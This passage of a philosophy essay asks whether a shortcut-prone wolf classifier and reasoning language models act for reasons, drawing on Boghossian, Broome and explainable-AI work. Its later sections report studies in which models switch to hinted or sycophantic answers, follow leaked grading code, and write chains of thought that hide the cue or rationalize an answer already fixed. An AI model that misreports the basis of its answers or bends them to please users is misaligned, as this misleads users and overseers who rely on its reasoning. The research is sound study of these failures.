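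Boghossian therefore considers the idea that reasoning is following a rule. Someone who follows a policy of answering every email at once seems to treat the arrival of an email as a reason to reply. But it is hard to say what following a rule involves. If she has to represent the rule, notice that an email has arrived, and work out that the rule requires a reply, then following the rule already involves an inference, and explaining inference as rule-following would be circular.

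He also rejects the suggestion that following a rule is just being disposed to act in line with it. The rules of logic cover infinitely many cases, whereas our dispositions are finite. We also want to say that someone draws a conclusion because she follows the rule, and this would explain nothing if following it were only the disposition to draw such conclusions. In 2012 Boghossian accepted that rule-following might have no further analysis. That would stop the regress, but without an account of what following a rule consists in, we couldn't check whether the weight on the wolf classifier's snow unit amounts to it.

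By *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference*, Boghossian (2018) thought the regress had an answer. In basic cases, it simply strikes a reasoner that her premises support her conclusion, so she does not need to infer that they do. She can also act on this impression without a further inference. A tennis player may intend to hit a backhand if the ball comes to his left and a forehand if it comes to his right, and this general intention controls his strokes without his reasoning from it.

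The snow weight, like the tennis player's intention, leads from a condition to a response without an intervening inference. The lack of an inference therefore doesn't rule out calling the weight a taking, but the similarity doesn't show that it is one. Unlike the classifier, the player is trying to return the ball and could decide between points to play differently.

### Broome's "seeming right"

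In *Comments on Boghossian* (Broome, 2012), the philosopher John Broome argues that to follow a rule is to act on a disposition both to do something and for it to seem right relative to that rule. Someone who says 125 when asked to pick a number at random has nothing to check. If she gives 125 as the sum of 68 and 57, her answer seems right to her, and part of its seeming right is that she recognises it could turn out to be wrong.

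Broome describes "seeming right" as an attitude that includes a disposition to change one's mind if a check went badly, so it need not be a feeling. Someone who knows her multiplication tables may say at once that nine sixes are 54. If she checked by asking herself again, or by subtracting 6 from 60, and got a different result, her first answer would no longer seem right. She has this disposition even if she is too confident ever to check.

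If we run the wolf classifier on the same photograph twice, it does the same arithmetic and returns the same label. It has no second method for checking that label. If we supplied one, such as a separate program that measured the length of the animal's muzzle, nothing in the classifier would respond when the two disagreed. Even a probability close to one half, which might look like doubt, does not lead it to look again. On Broome's account, the classifier is therefore not following a rule, although its labels conform to one.

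If the classifier met Broome's condition, his account would also explain what was wrong with its reasoning. Broome holds that someone can go wrong either by making a mistake in following a rule or by correctly following an incorrect rule, and he counts both as reasoning. A classifier that called huskies wolves because of snow would be doing the second.

In *Broome on reasoning and rule-following*, Pettit objects that Broome's wider work on this subject doesn't solve the problem about rules that Saul Kripke drew from Wittgenstein. The problem is to say what makes it true that someone follows one rule rather than another that agrees with it in every case she has met. The wolf classifier raises it in a simple form, since a rule about snow and a rule about light patches agree on all its training photographs, and any test that separated them would leave other pairs of rules that agreed.

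Broome thinks his account satisfies the taking condition for beliefs, because someone who is disposed to believe a conclusion, and to have this seem right, implicitly takes the premises to support it. But he thinks we should not have required this from the start, and it is hard to state a matching condition for reasoning that ends in an intention. Wright (2012) goes further and concludes that we should drop the condition.

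### Taking something as a reason for action

Schlosser, in *Taking Something as a Reason for Action*, reaches a similar idea from the philosophy of action. On Davidson's theory, someone acts for a reason whenever a desire and a belief make sense of her action and cause it in the right way. Schlosser objects that a person can act on such a desire and belief without seeing anything that counts in favor of what she does. He distinguishes four kinds of explanation, each more demanding than the last.

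| What explains the action | Example |
|---|---|
| Some mental state | An image that appears too briefly to notice affects which drink someone picks |
| Mental states that also make the action rational | An addict takes the drug he wants, fully aware that he has no good reason to |
| The person's taking something as a reason | Someone carries an umbrella because her horoscope mentioned rain |
| The person's taking something as a reason when it is a good one | Someone carries an umbrella because there are thick clouds |

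The horoscope is a bad reason, and the brief image is a merely explanatory one. Saying that the wolf classifier answered for a bad reason treats the snow like the horoscope, and saying that it had no reason treats the snow like the image. On the second view, the snow is even less of a reason than the image if the classifier has no mental states.

Schlosser does not think that taking something as a reason requires an explicit thought about reasons, because people seldom have such thoughts when they act. He also thinks it requires more than a disposition to agree, when asked, that one thing is a reason for another. His example is George, who grew up among racists and is still inclined to assent to racist claims before he reflects on them, but rejects them whenever he does. The claims may affect what George does, even with his knowledge, without being considerations he acts on.

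Schlosser first proposes that taking something as a reason for an action means being disposed to cite it when asked what justifies the action. George would not answer that way. Schlosser adds that this disposition is not enough, since someone might offer a reason only because other people accept it, and that something must also happen in the person's own reasoning.

George's case shows that a feature can influence a person's thinking in a regular and intelligible way without being that person's reason. We can say that his racist inclinations are not his reasons because he stands by other beliefs that conflict with them. The classifier, by contrast, neither stands by its response to snow nor rejects it, and no one can ask it what justifies the answer "wolf".

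Boghossian would not accept dispositions to answer questions as the final account for people either. He considers the view that something is your reason if you would cite it when asked. He objects that what you would say later can only be evidence that the consideration moved you at the time, and cannot make it true that it did. For example, the shoppers who chose the rightmost stockings would have cited quality, but the psychologists who studied them disagree about whether quality moved them.

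### A thinner notion of reasoning

One could respond to these difficulties by dropping the requirement that the model take the feature to support its output. In *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022) treat a motivating reason as information that plays a certain role in determining the output, and do not require the system to be aware of it. On this account, the information that the picture shows snow can be the wolf classifier's reason for answering "wolf", even if the classifier does not take the snow to support that answer. This notion of reasoning is deliberately minimal.

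Baum and colleagues want people who act on a system's recommendation to be properly responsible for their decisions. In their example, a hiring system ranks April, a Black woman, last among the applicants for a management job, possibly because of her race and gender. Herbert, the human resources manager, needs an explanation of the recommendation if he is to be responsible for accepting or rejecting it. They argue that an explanation in terms of reasons suits him especially well, above all when he disagrees with the recommendation. If the system's reason was April's race, or the university she attended, he can ask whether that counts against her and compare it with his own reasons.

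The functional account handles some of the hypothetical wolf classifiers well. In both the idle-shape and the jolt classifier, the information that the animal is shaped like a wolf makes no difference to the output. The shape is therefore not the reason for either classifier's answer, and the snow is the best candidate.

The account has more trouble with the depressed man. The information that he is having fun determines his next thought, and different information would have led to a different one. If that is enough for reasoning, he reasons from his enjoyment to the world's suffering, which seems wrong. A defender could also require the information to work as evidence does, by combining with other information that bears on the same question. The Waterbirds network comes close to this, since the bird and the background each push its score towards one label or the other, whereas the depressed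 man's enjoyment is not weighed against anything.

Even this stronger requirement might be easy to meet. A set of kitchen scales also adds up several influences and gives one result, but we don't think the flour is its reason for pointing to 500 grams. The defender can answer that a state of the network carries information about the bird, while flour is not information about anything. But then the account depends on what counts as representing the snow, which was already in doubt for the wolf classifier.

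Schmidt, Baum and colleagues argue in a later paper, *The Reasons of AI Systems*, that it can be fitting to explain a system's outputs by its own practical reasons and reasoning. They start from the fact that people rely on AI systems because the systems perform well. One could continue the argument by saying that a system could hardly perform so well, over so many cases, unless it responded to considerations that support its outputs.

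Shortcut cases show the limits of arguing from a model's success. The horse classifier that relied on a photographer's tag did almost as well as the neural network on the test photographs, and better performance would not have revealed which considerations it was responding to. The argument is weakest when the shortcut fails. A system's general reliability may support the claim that it has some reasons for its outputs, but it gives little support to the claim that the wolf classifier had a reason for calling a husky a wolf.

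### Graff's objections

In *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, Graff (2025) argues against both Baum and colleagues and Zerilli, who applied Dennett's theory to trained networks. People often describe the results of explainable AI methods, such as LIME, as a model's reasons. Graff divides theories of reason explanation into two families and argues that neither fits.

Theories of the first family hold that a reason explanation cites causes or dispositions. Someone who acts for a reason regards it as counting in favour of what she does, which is a normative attitude. Graff objects that it is unclear how a black-box model's causal or dispositional states could ground such an attitude.

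Baum and colleagues could reply that a feature can be a motivating reason without the model taking it to support its output. Broome's work gives them some help, because he argues that people can reason without thinking about what they have reason to do. Someone who avoids the lines on the pavement is following a rule, and stepping on a line will seem wrong to her, although she may see no reason to avoid them. But Broome still requires the reasoner to have a sense that a step is right and open to correction, and a follower of Baum and colleagues would have to do without this attitude too.

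The difficulty probably does not come from the model being a black box either. The part of the wolf classifier that learned from the photographs is a logistic regression, and anyone can read its weights. They show how much each feature raises the score for "wolf", but nothing in them looks like regarding snow as a point in favour of the answer. Graff's first objection therefore seems to apply to the wolf classifier even when we know everything about how it works. The objection is less conclusive for larger networks, where such an attitude may exist but be hard to find.

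On theories of the second family, we give someone's reason by interpreting her, which means showing her decision in a positive light from her own point of view. Graff infers that whoever gives the explanation must be able to answer normative why-questions about the decision-maker accurately, and must assume that the decision-maker has concerns and beliefs we can recognise. According to Graff, black-box models and the methods for explaining them meet neither condition.

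A person who had learned from the twenty photographs could explain why snow should count in favour of "wolf" by saying that every wolf she had seen was in snow. We can give nearly the same answer about the classifier, because snow went with wolves in its training, but that answer describes how it got its weights. The classifier keeps no record of the photographs that it could treat as support. Only the person would have an answer to a further question, such as why it matters to get the animal right.

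An explanation can be useful without showing anything in a positive light, as a defender of the functional account could point out. If April's race led to her low ranking, Herbert needs to know because it shows the ranking to be indefensible. But he could learn the same thing from a causal explanation. Calling race the system's reason also suggests that the system was trying to pick good managers and thought race was relevant. Herbert might then expect it to ignore plainly irrelevant facts about other applicants, as a person with that aim would. Graff warns that describing a model's outputs in this way can create false expectations and lead people to rely too much on the model.

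Both of Graff's objections therefore succeed against the claim that the wolf classifier has a motivating reason in the ordinary sense. Baum and colleagues can keep their less demanding definition, under which the classifier does have a reason, but then "the classifier answered for a bad reason" means little more than that information about snow determined its answer.

### What people want from reasons

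In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic and colleagues (2026) accept that good explanations require motivating reasons and hold that current methods of explaining opaque models cannot supply them. They recommend asking whether an algorithm is justifiable, which depends only on normative reasons. On their view, we can trust a justifiable model even if nobody can explain it.

This partly suits a case like Herbert's, since he could ask whether anything about April justifies rejecting her, whatever led to the ranking. But justifying outputs one at a time is a mistake, because it can miss shortcuts. When the wolf classifier correctly labels a wolf in snow, the animal's shape is an excellent normative reason for the answer, so the justification would be sound even though the shortcut stayed hidden. To justify using the classifier, we would have to consider how it behaves without snow, which is easier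 if we know what its answers depend on.

Peters, in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, argues that giving reasons for a decision often prompts people to think and act in ways that confirm what they said. A manager who says she rejected one applicant for lack of experience will be under some pressure to apply the same standard to the next. Systems that explain AI decisions do not regulate themselves like this. When LIME attributes the answer "wolf" to snow, this has no effect on how the classifier treats the next photograph.

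Peters's point is about how far we should trust explanations. Self-regulation is too strong a condition for having a reason, because someone can act for a reason that she never tells anyone. But people reasonably expect self-regulation when they hear that a decision was made for a reason, and the wolf classifier would not provide it.

### Animals, infants and experts

A condition strict enough to exclude the wolf classifier may also exclude creatures that clearly act for reasons. Butterfill, in *Two kinds of purposive action*, argues that some purposive actions happen because they are in fact reasonable, even though the agent isn't aware of any reason for them. Infants, dogs and rats act this way, and so do adults. For example, someone who sees the last bus about to leave may start running before considering whether they hope to reach it in time or to make the driver notice them and wait.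 Other actions happen because the agent finds them reasonable, and Butterfill thinks the two kinds need different explanations.

For the second kind, we cite what the agent believes, but for the first we can cite what must be true for the action to achieve its purpose in the normal way. Suppose Ashwin buys lilies to cheer Sarah up. If her liking lilies is necessary for the gift to work in the normal way, then on this model it is among his reasons, and this need not depend on anything he believes.

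This supports the claim by Baum and colleagues that a reason does not require awareness, but the support may not extend to the wolf classifier. Butterfill's unreflective agents have purposes, and care about the outcome even if they don't care whether they are acting reasonably. He contrasts purposive action, reflective or not, with mere responses, which we can explain by association. If Butlin is right that a network trained on labelled examples has no goals, the classifier's outputs are mere responses, unlike the lever-pressing of a rat that stops when it no longer wants the food.

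Boghossian accepts that his condition excludes animals as well as machines. He considers Kornblith's contrast between a frog and a piping plover, a small shore bird. The frog will suck up a pellet of birdshot as if it were a fly, and will do so again each time someone rolls another past. When a possible predator approaches the plover's nest, the bird pretends to have a broken wing and leads the animal away, but it stops doing this for a particular animal it has found to be harmless. Kornblith thinks the plover reasons, but Boghossian doubts it because he thinks reasoning requires the ability to have done otherwise.

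His reason is partly that he has chosen to study the notion of inference that matters when we assess how responsibly people manage their beliefs. He allows that a weaker notion, which covers transitions that depend on content, may describe what happens in animals, machines and the human visual system. So he and Baum and colleagues could agree about everything the wolf classifier does. They would still disagree about whether the weaker notion counts as reasoning, and the case of the depressed man is a good argument that it does not.

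Children are a harder case for Boghossian. He suggests that they acquire some idea of one thing following from another at about age three or four, when they learn to distinguish how things look from how they are. The boy playing hide-and-seek would then count as reasoning, but babies apparently would not, even though they look longer when one of two toys has vanished from behind a screen, as if they had worked out that there should be two.

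Much adult thinking is also too quick for any conscious thought about support. Someone who remembers that it rained all night concludes at once that the streets will be full of puddles. Boghossian replies that the taking is there but tacit. People with a new phone follow the instructions for unlocking it step by step. Later they unlock it while thinking about other things, but the rules still guide them, and they try to recall them when something goes wrong. The same case for a tacit taking is hard to make for the wolf classifier, which has no way to notice when its answers go wrong and nothing to recall when they do.

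Smithies, in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, doubts that takings could explain all the knowledge we ordinarily attribute to inference. Expert judgement seems hard to explain this way, since an experienced birdwatcher may identify a distant bird at a glance and be unable to list the features she relied on. Boghossian would probably say that she made no inference. He agrees that someone who sees a face and thinks "That's Paul" need not take her experience to support the belief, because the experience already presents the person as Paul.

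This reply matters for the wolf classifier, since labelling a photograph is more like recognising a face than like working out that the streets are wet. If recognition needs no taking, the classifier is not defective for lacking it. But snow would still not be the classifier's reason for its label, just as a shadow that makes someone mistake a coiled rope for a snake is not their reason for the mistake. Boghossian similarly says that a man who doesn't know he is colour-blind makes faulty judgements about colour, but that these do not show him to be irrational.

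The plover and the baby might meet a weaker version of the taking condition. In *The Study of Inference in Philosophy and Comparative Psychology*, Melis thinks research on reasoning points to an unreflective way of taking premises to support a conclusion. Melis also thinks both people and animals use inference to get an accurate and coherent picture of the world. The plover's behaviour suggests what to look for, since the bird treats an approaching animal as a sign of danger unless it has experience to the contrary.

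The wolf classifier is more like the frog. Retraining it on huskies in snow would weaken its response to snow, but a mere association can weaken too, so this would not show that the classifier had taken snow to support "wolf". A system would provide better evidence if it learned that one photographer always worked in winter, then stopped relying on snow in that photographer's pictures while still relying on it in everyone else's.

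## Does the answer change for language models that reason in text?

The wolf classifier's only input is a picture, so it could never learn that one photographer always worked in winter. A language model could read this in its prompt, the text it receives. It could also write that snow is weak evidence, weigh the snow against the length of the animal's muzzle, and respond to a message that the snow is irrelevant. Many language models now write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. They produce text piece by piece, and each piece depends on the text before it, so the steps can influence the answer.

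When a model reasons in text, some of the obstacles to crediting the classifier with reasons no longer apply. But text creates a new difficulty, because a model can write a good argument for an answer that was produced by something other than that argument.

### Planting a cue in the question

Researchers study what determines a language model's answer by adding a cue to the prompt that has nothing to do with why an answer is right. In "Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think" (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions, some of them preceded by worked examples. In one version, they reordered the options in the examples so that the right answer was always (A). The models could pick up this shortcut from a single prompt, without any change to their weights. In another version, the user suggested an answer. When the cue pointed to a wrong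 answer, accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points across thirteen tasks.

When a cue changed the model's answer, the reasoning steps often changed too. One question was whether the footballer Wayne Rooney could plausibly have shot from outside "the eighteen" (the penalty area). Without a cue, the model wrote that this was part of soccer, but with a cue for the opposite answer, it wrote that the phrase probably came from American football or golf.

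In the 2025 paper "Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think", Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic extended the method to reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought. They asked each question with and without a hint, and examined the cases in which the answer switched to the hinted option. The six kinds of hint included the user's opinion, a black square marking an option, a block of data containing an answer, and what looked like leaked grading code.

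Hints vary a good deal in their effect. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) reports that models followed hints about the user's opinion 45.5% of the time, more often than any other type. In an earlier test by James Chua and Owain Evans, hints shifted the answers of the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 only 4% to 15% of the time. When researchers repeated Anthropic's test in 2026 on thirty models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, all thirty sometimes switched to a wrong hinted answer. Whether a model truthfully reports the basis for its answer is a separate question. Cornish and Rogers (2025) found that DeepSeek R1 acknowledged 94.6% of strong harmful hints but under 2% of helpful ones.

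### Three routes from cue to answer

A change in the answer shows that the cue was a cause, but the cue could have worked in at least three ways.

| Pattern | What the cue does | What the written steps do |
|---|---|---|
| Testimony | Serves openly as evidence | Cite the cue and draw the answer from it |
| Idle steps | Fixes the answer directly | Nothing |
| Steered steps | Changes which steps the model writes | Produce the answer |

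Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, separated the direct route from the route through the steps. They examined chains of thought that did not mention the hint although the answer had switched to it. Let x be the question and x_h the question with the hint, and let c and c_h be the steps that the model writes in each case. If p(x, c) is the probability of the hinted answer given a question and some steps, then

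direct effect = average of p(x_h, c) − p(x, c)

indirect effect = average of p(x, c_h) − p(x, c)

The first formula adds the hint but keeps the original steps. The second leaves the hint out but replaces the original steps with those the model wrote when it had the hint. Suppose the hinted answer has a probability of 10% at first, 30% when only the hint is added, and 50% when only the steps are replaced. The direct effect is then 20 percentage points, and the indirect effect is 40.

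Zaman and Srivastava applied this to three small open models. The indirect effect was clearly above zero for every model and every set of questions when the hint was that a Stanford professor favoured an answer, and it was often about as large as the direct effect. In general, the direct effect dominated when the hint was a block of data stating the answer, and the indirect effect dominated when the hint was black squares. The same model can therefore fit the idle pattern with one hint and the steered pattern with another, and a single hint can work by both routes at once.

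### When the cue is evidence

Following a cue can be reasonable. If a professor thinks the answer is (A), that is some evidence for (A), just as a lake is some evidence that the bird on it is a duck. A student who didn't know the answer would be sensible to defer. If a model writes that it is unsure and will go with the professor, and its answer depends on this, it is natural to read the professor's opinion as the model's reason, which need not be a bad one.

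Some evidence suggests that models weigh hints against the other information they have. The thirty models followed wrong hints less often than right ones, and almost all of them followed wrong hints more often on harder questions, where deferring to a hint makes more sense. The difference between right and wrong hints is weaker evidence than it looks, because the experimenters gave right hints only on questions the model had first answered wrongly, and models sometimes get such questions right on a second attempt without any hint.

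A wrong suggestion can also come with an argument. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) paired wrong suggestions with mistaken justifications drawn from other models' answers. DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 Plus, which otherwise did well on the problems, became highly vulnerable to these suggestions, while Gemini 3 Flash was the most resistant. Someone who accepts a plausible but mistaken argument has reasoned badly, and the causal chain need not be unusual.

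The cue is harder to see as evidence when the user merely wants a particular answer. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) reports that a model gave way on about 66% of questions in one set in such cases, compared with about 90% when the user gave an argument. The difference suggests some sensitivity to reasons. But a user's wanting an answer doesn't make it more likely to be right, so it is hard to explain the 66% as a response to evidence. The model's behavior is more like Davidson's flower garden story, in which one person's desire causes another's without being a reason for it.

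The user's wish might still be a reason for saying something. An employee who agrees with her boss to keep him happy has a reason for what she says, though not for believing it. Hans was in a similar position if he stopped tapping to get a carrot.

### When the steps are idle

The clearest examples of idle steps are those that contradict the answer. *Internal Reasoning vs. External Control* (2026) describes eight failures on difficult arithmetic problems. In each, the model derived the right answer, wrote that the hint was wrong, and then gave the hinted value.

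DeepSeek R1 was asked about a competent 87-year-old patient who refuses insulin. The prompt also contained leaked grading code that favoured appointing a legal guardian. R1's chain of thought argued repeatedly that doctors should respect her refusal, and ended with that conclusion. R1 then wrote a shorter argument for a guardian and gave that as its answer. The first argument did not affect the answer, and R1 may have written the second to fit an answer it had already settled on.

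*Hearing is Believing?* (2026), which tests models that take sound as input, describes a model that answered a problem correctly and then received a misleading follow-up. Its calculations stayed mostly the same until the last one, where the result changed to match the user's suggestion.

In these cases the model writes down the right derivation, which would be a good reason for a different answer, but the hint determines the output. The derivation resembles the evidence that Turri's juror disregards in favour of a coin toss. It is unclear whether the hint is a reason. Boghossian thought it absurd to say both that snow shows the animal is a wolf and that snow is no evidence of this. The eight failures come close to that, because the model rejects the hint in writing and then gives the answer the hint suggests. If the output expresses a judgement at all, the hint looks more like a merely explanatory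 reason for it than a ground.

It is harder to show that steps are idle when they agree with the answer. One test replaces the whole chain with three dots and checks whether the answer changes. Zaman and Srivastava found that the answer usually stayed the same when the hint was a professor's opinion. However, the hint remains in the prompt, so the model may get the answer from it once the steps are gone, even if it had relied on the steps before. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (Šekrst, 2026) describes a more selective method, by Martin Tutek and colleagues, which removes the information in a single step from the model's weights. Some steps proved necessary for the answer, and others did not.

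### When the cue steers the steps

The best evidence that a cue can steer reasoning steps comes from copying those steps into a prompt without the cue. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* tested a version of DeepSeek R1 on multiple-choice questions that included a professor's wrong suggestion. The researchers selected chains of thought that never mentioned the professor but ended in the suggested answer. They copied the first few sentences of each chain into a prompt without the suggestion and had the model continue a hundred times from each starting point. The more sentences they copied, the more often the model generally reached the wrong answer. Since these prompts didn't mention the professor, the copied sentences must have carried the influence.

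The researchers suggest that the hint nudges many small choices, such as which fact to bring up or whether to reconsider a claim. It might raise the chance of a sentence that supports the hinted answer from 5% to 10%, and many such nudges would add up. Hinted chains also contained fewer words such as "wait" and "alternatively", which often mark a change of direction. The resulting arguments were plausible enough that stronger models, which could easily answer the questions on their own, often accepted them.

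*Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) provides evidence from the opposite direction. On a reasoning-heavy task, restoring the reasoning that a model had written without pressure from the user recovered most of the answers it had lost under pressure.

In 2025, Anthropic researchers traced this sort of influence inside Claude 3.5 Haiku. They asked it a question that involved multiplying the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and added that the user had got 4 by hand. The model cannot calculate this cosine directly. It wrote that the cosine was about 0.8, which gives 4 when multiplied by 5, but the true value is about 0.76. The researchers identified the internal features that contributed to "0.8" and found that the model had worked backwards, dividing the user's answer of 4 by 5.

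They confirmed this by suppressing the features for 4, for 5 and for dividing by 5, and each suppression moved the output away from 0.8. When they changed the suggested answer, the model's steps changed to reach the new one. On an easier problem that required the square root of 64, the model wrote 8 whatever answer the user suggested. So whether a cue steers the steps can depend on whether the model can do the calculation.

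### Are steered steps a deviant chain?

Steered steps are the most promising candidate so far for a true deviant chain, in which a reason causes what it supports but in the wrong way. A cosine of 0.8 supports the answer 4, and writing it down helps cause that answer, but the model wrote 0.8 only because 4 was already the favoured answer. This seems to meet the conditions for deviance.

The case of the enraged juror also supports this diagnosis. She would have convicted anyone, so her verdict did not depend on whom the evidence incriminated. The model would likewise have reached whatever answer the user suggested. If the user had said 3, it would have written a cosine of about 0.6 and concluded that the answer was 3. The process as a whole leads to the suggested answer, and the considerations in between change to fit it.

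However, a causal chain is deviant only if it goes wrong after the reason, and here the irregularity comes before it. Once the model has written 0.8, it gets to 4 in the ordinary way, by multiplying by 5. The copied sentences support this, since they pushed the model towards the hinted answer even without the hint. In the juror's case, by contrast, the evidence produced the verdict only through her rage.

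A better comparison is a different juror, who dislikes the accused and so dwells on the incriminating testimony and hardly thinks about the alibi. The testimony convinces her. Her dislike explains why she gave it so much attention, but the testimony is still her ground for the verdict. We would call her biased, but we would not normally say that she had no reason for the verdict or that her reason caused it by accident.

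Mele's example of Fred, whose pencil slipped during a test, does not support the deviant reading. The slip came before Fred's intention. He gets the answer right by luck, but he still fills in "b" because he intends to. Similarly, a model that works backwards from a user's suggestion may be right by luck if the suggestion happens to be correct, but the route from its written step to its answer is still ordinary.

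A simpler description of the fault in the cosine case is that the reasoning is circular, and so gives a bad reason. Someone who trusts the user's answer can reasonably infer that the cosine must be about 0.8, but she would be wrong to treat this as a check on the answer, because she derived it from that answer. Wittgenstein similarly imagined a man who buys several copies of the same newspaper to make sure that what it says is true. The cosine case also differs from the jolt classifier, where a husky's shape would have set off the same surge. Here the number in the step matters, and the model selects it because it yields the answer.

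A case involving job applications fits the deviant reading better. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* found that a candidate's ethnicity and gender affected how often a model wrote that the candidate was "too senior for a mid-level role", and whether it went on to mention the advantages of seniority. These statements in turn affected the final evaluation. Seniority may be a genuine reason not to hire someone for a junior post, so the model need not have invented anything. But seniority decided the evaluation partly because the candidate's gender or ethnicity had made the model less likely to mention its advantages.

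The standard adapted from Keil asks whether a person would accept the way she reached her judgement, and it also favours the deviant reading here. A fair-minded manager who learned that she had excused seniority in men but not in women would probably not accept it. But it seems to me at least as natural to say that seniority is still her ground and that prejudice made her give it too much weight, since people often weigh real considerations unfairly and we rarely say that they did not act on them. The deviant reading needs a case in which a consideration leads to a conclusion, but not even partly because it supports that conclusion, and these experiments do not provide one.

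### Telling a model to ignore the cue

Researchers can give a language model counter-evidence, which they could not give the wolf classifier. They can then check whether a cue's effect disappears, as it should if the model was drawing an inference, or persists, as an association would.

Telling a model to ignore a cue often fails. *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that GPT-4 and GPT-4o kept moving towards an "expert" estimate even when told not to follow it. In *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026), models rated how aversive a task was after using a tool whose description suggested relief. Researchers then told the models to judge by the task's outcome alone and to treat the description as "cosmetic". Gemini and Grok still gave lower ratings, and the instruction made no significant difference. Claude Opus 4.5 stopped using the tool.

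Models that grade other models' work show the same susceptibility. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) tested eight models by showing them random scores presented as earlier evaluations. The scores shifted the judgements of seven models, by slight to fairly large amounts. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) reports that telling models to disregard such scores does not remove their effect. But in a test of GPT-4.1 on 441 real examples, a warning reduced the estimated effect on accuracy to zero, with a margin of about five percentage points either way.

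An irrelevant number that keeps biasing a model's estimate after the model has been told to disregard it seems more like an association, such as a white coat bringing the word "doctor" to mind, than like a premise. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (2025) adds some support by locating the influence of irrelevant numbers in a model's early layers and calling the effect there "shallow".

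But information can still be good evidence after someone is told to ignore it. A judge may tell jurors to disregard a confession because the police obtained it illegally. A juror who can't put it out of her mind may still be reasoning from it, since the confession is as good a sign of guilt as before. Likewise, models told to disregard an earlier score that was presented as genuine may still be reasoning from it. A fairer test would tell them that the scores were random and explain how the experimenters had generated them. If the scores still had the same effect, they would be much harder to regard as reasons.

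Even that result would not show that language models never reason. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65 and then estimated the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. The median estimate was 25% among those who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65, although they all knew the number came from the wheel. Nobody treated the number as a reason for their estimate, but these people could still reason well about other things.

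### One desire?

All this assumes that a language model can have reasons. In *What are large language models doing?*, Frankish (2024) argues that it can, but that it has far fewer than its conversation suggests. He adopts Dennett's approach, which requires no particular internal states, to give the models the benefit of the doubt.

Frankish asked ChatGPT where the novelist Balzac was married, and it named Berdychiv in Ukraine. He then asked whether Balzac had been in Rome that day, where the bride had been, and where a reader called Sally should go to see the town where her favourite author was married. The replies were all consistent with one another, and Frankish thinks we could have predicted them only by crediting the model with the belief that Balzac was married in Berdychiv. The wolf classifier's task did not allow it to use a belief about snow in so many ways.

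Action requires desires as well as beliefs, and Frankish credits language models with only one desire, to play what he calls the chat game. Playing it means giving replies that are cooperative by the standards of human conversation, which include truthfulness and relevance. He credits them with no other desires because Dennett's strategy assigns a system the desires it ought to have given its needs, and informing or comforting people would not satisfy any need of a language model. He concludes that language models are "cognitively rich but conatively bankrupt", meaning that they have many beliefs but almost no desires.

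On this view, a model that gives a hinted answer has an unexpected kind of reason, namely that it believes giving the answer is a good move. A user's stated preference could then be a reason for the move without being evidence for the answer, though the move would break the rule about truthfulness. Frankish holds that people reason explicitly by committing themselves to premises and acting on the results, and that a language model imitates this without the more basic abilities that put it to use. The model's written steps might therefore influence its next move without being reasoning in this fuller sense.

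The argument from needs is open to question. According to Butlin, reinforcement learning can give a system goals, and developers use it to train reasoning models such as DeepSeek R1. Frankish says people have more than one desire because what they say is connected to much that they do besides talking. Language models that operate software tools have at least some behaviour of this sort, so the case for limiting them to the chat game is weaker than it was for the chatbot he tested.

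### A formal test for what an agent is after

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, offer a test that could help to identify such goals. Alice waters her plants to make them grow. If they were certain to grow anyway, she would have no reason to water them. In general, an agent intends an outcome if guaranteeing it under some other course of action would make that alternative at least as good. If π is what the agent does, π′ an alternative, and U the value of the results to the agent, the central condition is

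E[U under π] ≤ E[U under π′, with outcome Y fixed as it would be under π]

where E is the expected value. Y can be a set of outcomes, but it must not include any that the condition could do without. This excludes side effects. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. Guaranteeing the money would remove his reason for starting the fire, but guaranteeing the destruction of the car would not.

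Observers rarely know what an agent values, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural version, in which they guarantee an outcome and see whether the agent changes what it does. They apply it to a shortcut case, an agent that learned to collect a coin in the video game CoinRun, where the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers put the coin directly in front of it, the agent still went on to the end. By this test, getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for what it did. An agent trained with coins in varied places did change course.

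The test works on language models too. GPT-4 told a user with a suspected heart attack to call for help and not to treat himself. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended aspirin. Ward and colleagues take this as evidence that GPT-4 had intended the user to seek help.

However, the test cannot show that a cue in the input was a reason. Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intend only outcomes that its decision influences and that in turn affect what it values. The snow in a photograph and the professor's opinion in a prompt are there before the model responds, so they cannot be intended outcomes. The test concerns a model's aim in giving an answer, not its grounds for that answer. Two models might both aim at the right answer while one relied on the professor's opinion and the other on a calculation.

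The test could still reveal whether a model follows a user's suggestion in order to please. An experimenter would guarantee that the user would be equally happy with any answer, and see whether the model went back to its own. But the guarantee would have to be in the prompt, where the new wording might affect the answer for some other reason. Ward and colleagues ran into this problem when GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, then refused once the user claimed to know already how to make it. Taken at face value, this result implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user. But the new sentence also named the explosive in plain English, which may have been enough to trigger the refusal.
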